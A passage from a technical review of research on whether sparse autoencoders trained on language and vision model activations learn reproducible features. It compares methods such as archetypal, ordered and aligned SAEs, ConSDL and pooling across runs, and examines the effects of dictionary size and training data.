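Language models may contain many such regions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama-3.1-8B arranges concepts such as temperature, age, colour and day of the week along smooth curves and surfaces, or manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the model seems to use this arrangement.

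An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. It can *capture* the curve with a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span the subspace containing it. The same group then represents every point on the curve, and the latents' strengths give the position. Alternatively, the SAE can *tile* the curve, with each latent covering one stretch.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of the model and added latents to the reconstruction of each manifold one at a time, starting with the most useful. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. A few latents would have been enough if the SAEs had captured the manifolds, but the SAEs had spread them over many overlapping latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. On the manifold for years, some latents fired every ten years, tracking the final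 digit, and others carried information about the decade.

Latents can tile a curve in many ways, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds may lead to different but equally valid tilings. They infer this from the geometry and don't compare SAEs trained from different seeds. The argument seems stronger for some concepts than for others. Temperature has no natural divisions, so the boundaries between latents could fall anywhere. But the days of the week form seven separate clusters, and the SAEs had latents selective for each day, so another run would probably divide the circle in the same places.

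It is also unclear how much of the measured instability could be due to manifolds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents mostly concern spelling, which doesn't look much like temperature or colour. Latents that finely tile a simple circle would also still match across runs at a cutoff of 0.7, as in the plane. A direct test would be to find the latents for one manifold in several runs and check whether they cover the same subspace in each run even though the individual latents differ.

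Such a test would need a good way to find the groups of latents. For colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues found that statistics on which latents fire together revealed the groups, but decoder cosines didn't. Matching rules based on decoder directions could therefore miss that two dictionaries cover the same manifold.

### When sparse codes are unique

The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. Under the spark condition introduced earlier, reconstructions from at most *k* latents are unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2*k*. If 2*k* or fewer directions sum to zero with nonzero weights, moving half of them to the other side of the equation gives two different combinations of at most *k* latents with the same sum.

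Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the artificial dictionary has a spark of at most 3 and fails the condition for every *k* ≥ 2. Yet SAEs recovered 80 of its 100 directions. Failing the condition makes some combinations ambiguous, but the rest of the dictionary can still be reproducible.

Nobody can check every combination of features in a real dictionary to see whether it meets the spark condition. Directions in general position meet it whenever 2*k* is no greater than the number of dimensions, but this means little when reconstructions are imperfect, because the condition excludes only exact ties. A TopK SAE on GPT-2 that leaves 11% of the variance unexplained can reconstruct an activation almost equally well with different combinations of features.

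Coherence takes near-ties into account. The coherence *μ* of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions, and a classical guarantee of unique sparse codes requires

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k - 1}$$

For *k* = 64, the guarantee requires a coherence below 0.008. But any set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.035, so no dictionary of the size used in the main GPT-2 experiment can meet this requirement. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so SAEs could still agree without meeting it, though the guarantee can't explain why they do.

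Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a related condition called restricted isometry. It requires combinations of a few latents to keep roughly the length they would have if the latents were perpendicular:

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert^2 \le \lVert W_d\,\mathbf{f} \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert^2$$

They apply it only to groups of latents that the SAE uses together, since ambiguity among latents that never occur together doesn't matter. Under some further assumptions about how varied the data is, they prove that SAEs with low enough reconstruction error learn nearly the same dictionary and activations.

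SAEs can learn similar dictionary directions but activate different latents on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that even a perfectly reproducible dictionary can allow several equally good sets of latent activations. They also measured this difference on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and *k* = 40. Matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but when two SAEs processed the same model activation, only about 23 of the 40 active latents in one corresponded to active latents in the other (an intersection-over-union of 0.40).

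There is direct evidence that near-dependence among latents contributes to this failure in real models. Nelson and colleagues took an SAE that allows negative activations and added a penalty for departing from restricted isometry. They then chose the active latents with a separate search that repeatedly adds the latent that best explains the remaining activation. The penalty raised the overlap between seeds from 0.40 to 0.47 on Pythia, although the directions agreed slightly less. On the vision model DINOv2, the overlap rose only from 0.37 to 0.39.

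### Encoders and optimization

An SAE's encoder might also select the wrong latents even when the dictionary is good. It scores every latent in a single pass, so it can't lower one latent's score when another already accounts for part of the activation. Nelson and colleagues compared this design with an encoder that makes five passes and uses the result of each to correct the next. The SAEs in the table all allow negative activations and have the penalty just described. The artificial data has 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time.

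| Data | Encoder | Reconstruction error | Average decoder cosine | Overlap of active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial | One pass | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Artificial | Five passes | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | One pass | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-160M | Five passes | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2 | One pass | 0.237 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| DINOv2 | Five passes | 0.191 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

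On artificial data, the encoder's single pass was clearly the main obstacle, and removing it made the SAEs agree almost perfectly. On real activations, the better encoder also reduced the reconstruction error, so a single pass does limit real SAEs, but agreement between seeds fell. The encoder's limits therefore don't explain why dictionaries for these models disagree.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimization. Paulo and Belrose also blame the non-convexity of the SAE's loss function, which lets training settle in different local optima. A simple example shows the loss isn't convex. A dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) works as well as one with the same directions in the opposite order, but the average of the two has (0.5, 0.5) twice and can reconstruct only points on the diagonal. Paulo and Belrose add that TopK may worsen the problem, because a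 tiny change in the scores can replace one active latent with another.

Neither study tests this explanation directly. Non-convexity doesn't always prevent agreement, since TopK SAEs from different seeds found nearly the same directions in Song and colleagues' small artificial dataset. The five-pass results could also arise because real activations have no single best sparse description and a more flexible encoder can reach more of the alternatives.

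Paulo and Belrose also consider feature absorption as a cause. In absorption, a general latent, such as one for "starts with L", fails to fire on cases it should cover because a more specific latent, such as one for "lion", fires instead. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because it becomes more common with longer training, whereas in their experiments longer training made dictionaries agree more.

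Comparing the final losses of many runs with the same settings could help separate poor optimization from ambiguity in the training objective. If the runs with the lowest loss agree with each other more than the rest do, better optimization should make dictionaries more reproducible. If they disagree just as much, different dictionaries satisfy the objective about equally well.

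## Can dictionaries be trained so that they agree?

If many dictionaries satisfy the training objective about equally well, researchers can try to rule some of them out. They can restrict the decoder directions, tie each latent's encoder to its decoder, or calculate the latents' activations more carefully. They can also train several dictionaries as usual and keep the latents that recur. Most of these methods increase agreement, though the headline figures sometimes greatly overstate the increase. Agreement can also come from a shared starting point, which is at issue in a dispute over the first method below.

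### Latents built from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found severe instability in SAEs and proposed to anchor every latent to the data. Let the rows of *C* be representative points, usually the cluster centres that the k-means algorithm finds among the activations. Each decoder direction, a row of *D*, must then be a weighted average of these points:

$$D = WC, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

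Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the points (4, 0) and (0, 2) give (1, 1.5), but no choice of weights gives a negative coordinate. The convex hull of the points is the set of all such averages. A relaxed version lets each direction leave the hull by at most δ. Fel and colleagues report that the constraint makes dictionaries significantly more stable, and that the relaxed version reconstructs activations as well as the best existing SAEs.

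### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this stability comes from the way training starts. In the public implementation, every run uses the same cluster centres and *W* starts as the identity matrix, so *D* equals *C* before training begins. The encoder weights and data order differ between runs, but the decoder directions, which the stability score compares, start out identical. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison start from different random decoders.

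Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two dictionaries agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where dictionaries that start far apart move closer together. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine which dictionary is learned. To test for it, they plotted the distance between two runs throughout training, not just at the end. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and measured the distance between runs as the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run.

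| SAE | Starting decoder | Distance at start | Distance after 50 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Random | High | 0.17 |
| Archetypal | Same cluster centres | 0 | About 0 |
| Archetypal | Random | 0.88 | 0.35 |

The standard archetypal SAE's line is flat at zero because its two runs were identical from the start, so it is not evidence of convergence. Archetypal SAEs that started from random weights were initially about as far apart as expected by chance. They did converge, but ended up about twice as far apart as ordinary SAEs.

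However, the slow convergence could be due to a poor random start as well as the constraint. If the random weights spread over many cluster centres, the average falls near the middle of the data, far from any cluster.

A second experiment avoids this problem by giving an ordinary SAE the k-means initialization. Brzozowski and Chung ran it on Pythia and DINOv2. For DINOv2, they used Fel and colleagues' example of image patches from pictures of rabbits. The distances here are averages after one-to-one matching.

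| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia distance | Pythia explained variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone produced the closest agreement, and adding the constraint made both agreement and reconstruction worse. Brzozowski and Chung also removed the constraint from an archetypal SAE and got exactly the same numbers as in the last row. An archetypal SAE without its constraint is an ordinary SAE with a k-means start, so this result isn't independent confirmation.

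Their other objection is that activations often share a large average component, which inflates the cosine similarity between them. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but once you subtract their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. The cluster centres had an average cosine with each other of 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2 before centring, and about zero on both afterwards. The effect is largest for poor matches. If all the vectors have similar lengths, the offset on Pythia would raise a cosine of 0 to 0.36, but a cosine of 0.8 only to about 0.87.

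Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardization step that would remove this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. Fel and colleagues may still have used it for their published figures, because the code behind a paper can differ from a public example. The argument about the shared start holds either way, since the experiments above all use centred activations.

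The critique shows convincingly that Fel and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the starting point. It is weaker evidence on whether archetypal SAEs are reproducible in practice. Cluster centres come from the data, so two laboratories that each ran k-means on their own sample might start from similar dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung did not test this, because they used one fixed set of centres for all archetypal runs. They also studied only one image class and one layer of one language model, and did not search for better settings. Gerasimov and colleagues also couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text activations, which gives some independent support to the poor reconstruction on Pythia.

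### Ordered latents

Another way to narrow the choice of dictionaries is to give the latents a fixed order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an SAE to reconstruct activations from only its first ℓ latents, where ℓ varies at random:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:\ell} \rVert^2$$

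The first latent contributes to all of these reconstructions and the last to almost none, so training puts the most useful directions first. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do the same with only a few group sizes, so training doesn't determine the order within each group.

Fixing the order of the latents improves agreement only if it changes which directions the SAE learns, because matching methods already ignore the numbering. Agreement did improve on artificial data with 100 true directions in 80 dimensions, where the average cosine between matched latents from different seeds was 0.66 for ordered SAEs and 0.57 for ordinary ones. The ordered SAEs also had much lower reconstruction error. In these runs, Wang and colleagues also froze the latents one at a time, starting with the first, so that later latents could adjust to the earlier ones. When they repeated the comparison on Song and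 colleagues' artificial data, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the alternatives and reconstructed the data less accurately.

The results on Gemma-2-2B were also mixed. Ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents agreed less overall than Matryoshka SAEs and had slightly worse reconstruction. But their early latents agreed more, and this advantage over one Matryoshka variant lasted until between the first 1,024 and 2,048 latents. Ordering therefore seems to concentrate agreement in the most important part of the dictionary, which may be enough for someone who only studies that part.

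### Aligned encoders

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), who criticize archetypal SAEs, propose their own constraint in *Aligned Training*. They require the dot product of each latent's encoder vector **e** and decoder vector **d** to be exactly 1. The reason is clearest when a single latent reconstructs the activation and there are no offsets. If the activation is *s***d**, the encoder must output *s* to reconstruct it perfectly, and it does so only if **e** · **d** = 1.

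In ordinary SAEs, many latents have a product near 1, but a second group has products near zero. Latents in the second group are less likely to have a close match in another dictionary (the product and the best match have a correlation of 0.65) and tend to be harder to interpret (a correlation of 0.32).

To enforce the constraint, aligned training learns a free vector **a** for each latent and adds as much of the decoder direction as the product requires:

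$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{a} + \frac{1 - \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^2}\,\mathbf{d}$$

For example, if **d** = (1, 0) and **a** = (0.4, −0.75), their dot product is 0.4, so the method adds 0.6**d** and gets (1, −0.75). This is the encoder direction from the first section's toy dictionary, where it stopped a latent from firing on a point that another latent already covered. Weight tying, an older and stricter constraint, would not allow this encoder because it sets **e** equal to **d**. In Brzozowski and Chung's experiments, weight tying made reconstruction worse.

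Aligned training doesn't appear to worsen reconstruction. Across three dictionary sizes on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, it improved reconstruction at most levels of sparsity. It also reduced dead latents from about 20% to almost none in ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. For TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma, it kept dictionaries from different seeds closer together throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung plot this last improvement but don't report its size.

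Some of the gain may come from having fewer dead latents, since the stability measure includes them in its average. Comparing only the latents that fire would show how much the constraint improves their stability.

The constraint fixes one number per latent but doesn't restrict the decoder's direction, so it can't resolve the ambiguity in the map example either. Both compass dictionaries satisfy it, since every latent can use its own unit-length decoder direction as its encoder.

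### Better activations

The identifiable SAE of Nelson and colleagues combines changes described earlier: negative activations, the penalty for near-dependence and, in one version, the five-pass encoder. Adding the first two to an ordinary TopK SAE one at a time shows where the improvement came from:

| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Average decoder cosine | Overlap of active latents |
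| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With negative activations and the penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

On Pythia, the whole gain came from negative activations, and the penalty partly undid it. Negative activations let an SAE use one latent for both a direction and its opposite, where an ordinary SAE needs two. On DINOv2, negative activations barely changed the overlap of active latents (0.52 with and without them), and the penalty raised it to 0.59. On a benchmark that tests whether researchers can remove a misleading cue from a classifier by deleting latents, the score fell from 0.38 for TopK to 0.35 with both changes.

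Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the learned encoder altogether. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), solves a small optimization problem for each activation vector:

$$\min_{\mathbf{f} \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{x} - W_d\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{b}_d \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

For the point (3, 4) and the toy dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the solution with λ = 0.1 activates only the third latent, at strength 4.9. The sparsity penalty reduces the strength by 0.1, so ConSDL then recalculates the strengths of the chosen latents without the penalty and gets 5. It uses these activations to update the dictionary, and solves for new ones at the next step. To discourage duplicates, it also penalizes pairs of latents that activate together if their decoder directions are too similar.

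Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on GPT-2, Pythia-160M, DINOv2 and the vision model CLIP, with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity for each. Across seeds, matched decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.84, and matched latents' activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six types of SAE. Some of the six do poorly, so the gain over the best alternative on each measure is more informative. That gain was 1.9% for directions and 13.3% for activations. ConSDL therefore mainly improves how consistently corresponding latents from different runs activate on the same input. In earlier SAEs, they often failed to do so even when their directions matched.

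ConSDL reconstructed activations about as well as the other methods. Its main drawback is the computation it requires, because it has to run an iterative solver for every activation vector. Choi and colleagues haven't established whether the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

Better activations were not enough on their own. Choi and colleagues added the method's components one at a time, using dictionaries of 12,288 latents:

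| Version | CLIP: average cosine | CLIP: duplicates | Pythia: average cosine | Pythia: duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 |
| With recalculated strengths | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 |
| Full method | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

On Pythia, the solver alone left 9,767 latents dead. The version with the highest agreement on both models contained thousands of near-duplicate latents, and removing duplicates lowered its agreement score. Duplicates can therefore make a dictionary look more reproducible, so reports of agreement should include a count of them.

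ConSDL's success also makes the earlier evidence about encoders harder to interpret, because Nelson and colleagues' five-pass encoder reduced agreement on the same two kinds of data. One relevant difference is that ConSDL's problem is convex for a fixed dictionary, so the solver can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. The five-pass encoder learns its own weights along with the dictionary and selects active latents abruptly at every pass. The two methods also differ in other ways, and nobody has isolated what causes their different results.

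### Pooling several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues combined several ordinary SAEs instead of changing how a single one trains. They pooled the latents of independently trained GPT-2 dictionaries, discarding any latent whose cosine similarity with one they had already kept was at least 0.7. They then estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared across the runs, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible ones, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

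The resulting dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Its interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while its scores on two tests of deleting specific concepts fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.26 and from 0.11 to 0.09. When Gerasimov and colleagues started from the *least* reproducible latents instead, the new SAE reconstructed its inputs less accurately than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

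The method requires several times as much SAE training, though a pool of only four runs yielded mostly reproducible latents. They also tried, with less success, giving more weight in the loss to directions where activations vary little. That reduced instability but substantially worsened reconstruction.

Pooling for stability conflicts with pooling to build a more complete list of features. Choosing the latents that recur most often leaves out meaningful ones that only a few runs find, such as the latent for country names in Supreme Court citations. The new dictionary agrees with other runs largely because Gerasimov and colleagues selected its latents for recurrence.

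### Agreement and correctness

A method could make every run agree on the wrong directions. In the extreme case, freezing every SAE's decoder at the same random directions would make the dictionaries agree perfectly. The earlier experiments with frozen decoders suggest that these dictionaries would still score fairly well for interpretability, but they would reveal nothing about which directions the model uses.

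Artificial data allow researchers to measure agreement and correctness separately. Choi and colleagues built 16 datasets with between 3,072 and 12,288 true directions in 768 dimensions, and varied how much the directions differed in frequency. Across methods and datasets, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary and 0.99 with recovery of the true activations. ConSDL recovered both almost perfectly in all 16 datasets, while the other methods did much worse when there were many directions or when some were rare.

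This is good evidence that agreement is a useful guide to accuracy when runs start independently and the data really are sparse sums of fixed directions. But a correlation across such varied datasets mostly reflects the difference between easy and hard datasets, so it is weaker evidence that the more consistent of two methods is also the more accurate on the same data.

Wang and colleagues' artificial data allow that comparison. The table gives average cosines after one-to-one matching:

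| SAE | Agreement between seeds | Match to the true directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The ordered SAE has both the highest agreement between training runs and the highest accuracy. The ordinary SAE has higher agreement than the Matryoshka SAEs but is no more accurate. The ordered SAE's lead in accuracy is also much larger than its lead in agreement.

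Comparing the two columns shows whether different runs have the same errors. If two latents each have a cosine of *c* with the true direction and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about *c*². For the ordered SAE, 0.81² is 0.66, which matches the agreement in the table. For the ordinary SAE, 0.48² is 0.23, far below the observed 0.57. Even if every run had found the same true directions perfectly and missed the same others, agreement would be about 0.48. The ordinary SAEs must therefore have agreed partly on wrong directions, despite having different seeds and no constraint to make them agree.

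Two SAEs can also disagree without either being wrong. Nelson and colleagues argue that two SAEs that reveal different mechanisms can't both be correct, which holds if the model has a single true list of features. On the map with evenly spread positions, a constraint that made every run choose north, east, south and west would produce perfect agreement, but the choice would still be arbitrary.

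## Do features survive a change of dictionary size or training data?

If a layer of a model has one true list of features, a larger dictionary should contain the features in a smaller one and add others. New training text might change which of these features an SAE finds, but not the features themselves. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no entry breaks down into others), and they argue that SAEs don't find one. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that SAEs do find atomic features, starting with the most common ones.

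### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues used eight ReLU SAEs for GPT-2, each twice the size of the one before, from 768 latents to 98,304. To see what the extra latents do, they copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching, and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if a copied latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. It rises if the smaller SAE already had a latent for the same feature, because the reconstruction then includes that feature twice, for example at strength 6 instead of 3.

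Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same work, give the counts for adding each of 1,536 latents to the dictionary of 768:

| Highest cosine with a latent in the smaller dictionary | Latents | Lower the error | Raise the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 or below | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the larger dictionary's latents without a close match reduced the smaller dictionary's squared error when added to it. Adding all 657 at once cut the error by almost 10%, so the smaller dictionary was missing some information altogether. For example, one of these latents fires on "make sure", but the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary fires on words like "suggest" and "note" and has a cosine of only 0.35 with it. Different seeds can't explain most of the missing matches, because 94% of latents had a match when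 Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, compared with 57% here.

About a third of the latents with a close match still lowered the error, so a decoder cosine above 0.7 doesn't make a latent redundant. Bussmann and Leask call their cutoff somewhat arbitrary, and for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, latents switched from helpful to harmful at a cosine of about 0.4.

Leask and colleagues also swapped groups of similar latents between dictionaries instead of adding them. Using the larger dictionary's version almost always reduced the number of active latents, so the main benefit of these latents is sparsity. Many of them come from feature splitting, where several narrower latents in a large dictionary replace one broad latent in a small dictionary. For example, the 768-latent SAE has a single latent for weekdays, and the 49,152-latent SAE has separate ones for Monday, Tuesday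 and so on.

### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if they combined them. This suggests that larger dictionaries do more than split features to describe the same things in finer detail.

Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary has room for a latent for each of the nine combinations, so it can represent a blue square with one. Using one latent instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, as in the first section's toy dictionary, even though the combination adds no information.

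Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE expressed each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". It split the direction for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

GPT-4o-mini, given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, picked the latent's own description out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which means that much of the large dictionary can be built from a small one. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a list that is both complete and atomic, and advise choosing a size to suit the task.

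However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so components such as "German" and "scientist" leave much of the "Einstein" direction unexplained. The result also concerns the geometry of the dictionary, and related directions can share components even if GPT-2 never computes one concept from the others.

Larger dictionaries can also damage general features through absorption, as when a latent for "lion" fires in place of one for "starts with L". *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports more absorption in wider and sparser Gemma Scope SAEs. If absorption kept rising with width, even larger dictionaries would lose more general features. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption, according to Ghosh and colleagues.

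### The case for a fixed list

Peng and colleagues predict that they come back. Their theory assumes that every representation is a sum of at most *K* directions, or atoms, from a fixed list of *M*. A dictionary with *m* latents, where *m* is smaller than *M*, has to leave some atoms out. Their main theorem, the recovery principle, concerns which ones it keeps. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, with the atoms sorted from most to least common. The dictionary is guaranteed to recover atom *i* if

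$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

for some constant *C*. So an atom is safe if it is common enough compared with the total frequency of all the atoms that don't fit.

This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*-th atom falls as 1/*i*², the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to √*m*, which is about 362 when *m* is 131,072. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations. The theorem also assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, that the SAE is allowed to use the right number of latents per input, and that training gets reasonably close to the lowest possible error. A separate theorem relaxes the first assumption to cover a general feature that is active whenever a specific one is.

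The theory leads to three predictions:

1. Many features in a small dictionary have matches in every larger dictionary trained on the same data.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data share the features that are common in both datasets.
3. Large enough dictionaries contain both general features and the specific features that fall under them.

Peng and colleagues tested these on TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. The SAEs were trained on about 90 million vectors from each of two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Most of the texts came from question-and-answer datasets.

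They used two matching rules, both with a cosine cutoff of 0.7. Maximum matching finds the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs above the cutoff. Exclusive matching counts a pair only if neither latent has another candidate above the cutoff. In the earlier example with latents A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, three pairs pass the cutoff: A1 with B1, A2 with B1, and A2 with B2. Maximum matching gives two matches, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. Exclusive matching gives none, because each pair shares a latent with another pair.

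### Growing the dictionary

Under maximum matching, 72.6% of the directions in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary had a match in all five larger ones. The figure for Nemotron was 69.4%. Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs from another seed, which gives a useful point of comparison:

| Gemini dictionary | Matched after a change of seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
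| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 latents | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 latents | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 latents | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 latents, increasing the dictionary size loses few features beyond those lost by changing the seed. At 512, the additional loss is much larger. The comparison is rough because the smallest dictionary has to match eight larger ones and the largest only two, though larger dictionaries also offer more candidates for each match.

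The *share* of latents that match falls at large dictionary sizes, but their *number* rises throughout. Between seeds, it rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. This is consistent with larger dictionaries keeping a growing core of common features and adding rarer, less reproducible ones. The frequency data also fit this explanation. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen latent that persisted was more common than one that didn't in 80% to 92% of comparisons, though the relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

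Peng and colleagues tested the third prediction on words grouped by their first one or two letters, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by taxonomic rank. For each group, they picked the single latent that best identified its members and measured its accuracy on new examples. Average accuracy was highest with dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies.

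Words starting with "a" show a general feature disappearing and returning. The table gives the share of words in each group that activate the Gemini latent for "a":

| Dictionary size | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" have replaced the latent for "a" on most of those words. Their directions still contain some of the direction for "a", so Peng and colleagues call these latents molecules. In their example about pets, an SAE with room for one latent learns "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and loses the general "pet" latent. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, but then every dog requires two active latents.

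The number of active latents matters as well as the dictionary size. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per input in their smallest dictionaries and 128 in their largest. When they allowed 128 in every dictionary, the dip in the middle disappeared, which suggests that much of the splitting happened because the limit was too low.

### Changing the text

Peng and colleagues tested the second prediction by splitting 12 datasets into halves, once by whether they were built from Wikipedia and once at random. They trained a 16,384-latent SAE on each half and on the full collection. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across training sets, or 25% to 57% under the exclusive rule. For the baseline, principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most), at most 15% matched, with a median of 1%.

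Shared data may partly explain the upper end of the SAE range. The five training sets form ten pairs, and only two of those pairs share no dataset. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate components with similar variances. The comparison shows that similar data don't automatically produce similar directions, but a random-model control would be a harder test.

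Features that were common in both halves were much more likely to match, as the theory predicts. Across the comparisons between halves with no shared data, a matched latent was more common than an unmatched one 84% to 93% of the time, with each latent's frequency taken from the half where it was rarer.

Training text seems to matter more than the seed. The most direct evidence is a LessWrong forum post, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, which compares SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 by nearest-neighbour decoder cosine:

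| What changes | Latents with a match |
| --- | --- |
| Training text | 6–29% |
| Sparsity | 33–56% |
| SAE type | 43–60% |
| Seed | 55–83% |

The lowest figure comes from comparing TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories, with RedPajama, a large collection of mostly web text. SAEs trained on RedPajama and the Pile, both broad collections, still showed only 29% agreement. The dictionaries in these comparisons had 12,288 latents, and changing the seed at that size gave 55% agreement. The SAEs trained on different text shared a seed, which should have raised their agreement if it had any effect.

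These comparisons cover one layer of one small model, and the post's author warns that the matching rule may make the percentages slightly too high. Peng and colleagues' results suggest the same thing, though less clearly. They found 26% to 59% agreement across training sets, which is mostly lower than the agreement between Gemini seeds (87% at 4,096 latents and 55% at 32,768), but they didn't test seeds at 16,384 latents.

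Text could have such an effect partly because it determines which features occur together. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs mixed part of a feature's direction into the latents for features correlated with it, but not when the features were uncorrelated. Two SAEs trained on different corpora could therefore find the same feature but give it different directions.

The training text also affects how many features SAEs with different seeds share. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-2.8B that differed only in their seed. The pairs shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had generated, 22% on each of two sets of instructions and answers, and 13% on a third. Cho and colleagues attribute the drop to the instruction text being unfamiliar to Pythia, which hadn't been tuned on instructions. The choice among non-instruction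 sources mattered less. On Llama 3.2 1B, pairs shared 58% of their features when trained on either the Pile or the web collection FineWeb, and 55% on self-generated text.

The amount of training text also affects which features an SAE learns. When Ghosh and colleagues increased the training data for their Gemma-2-2B SAE from 5 million tokens to 50 million, the share of features it had in common with the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% to 29%. At 25 million tokens, its reconstruction was already very close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so a dictionary's features can keep changing long after its reconstruction has largely stopped improving.

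### Where the two cases conflict

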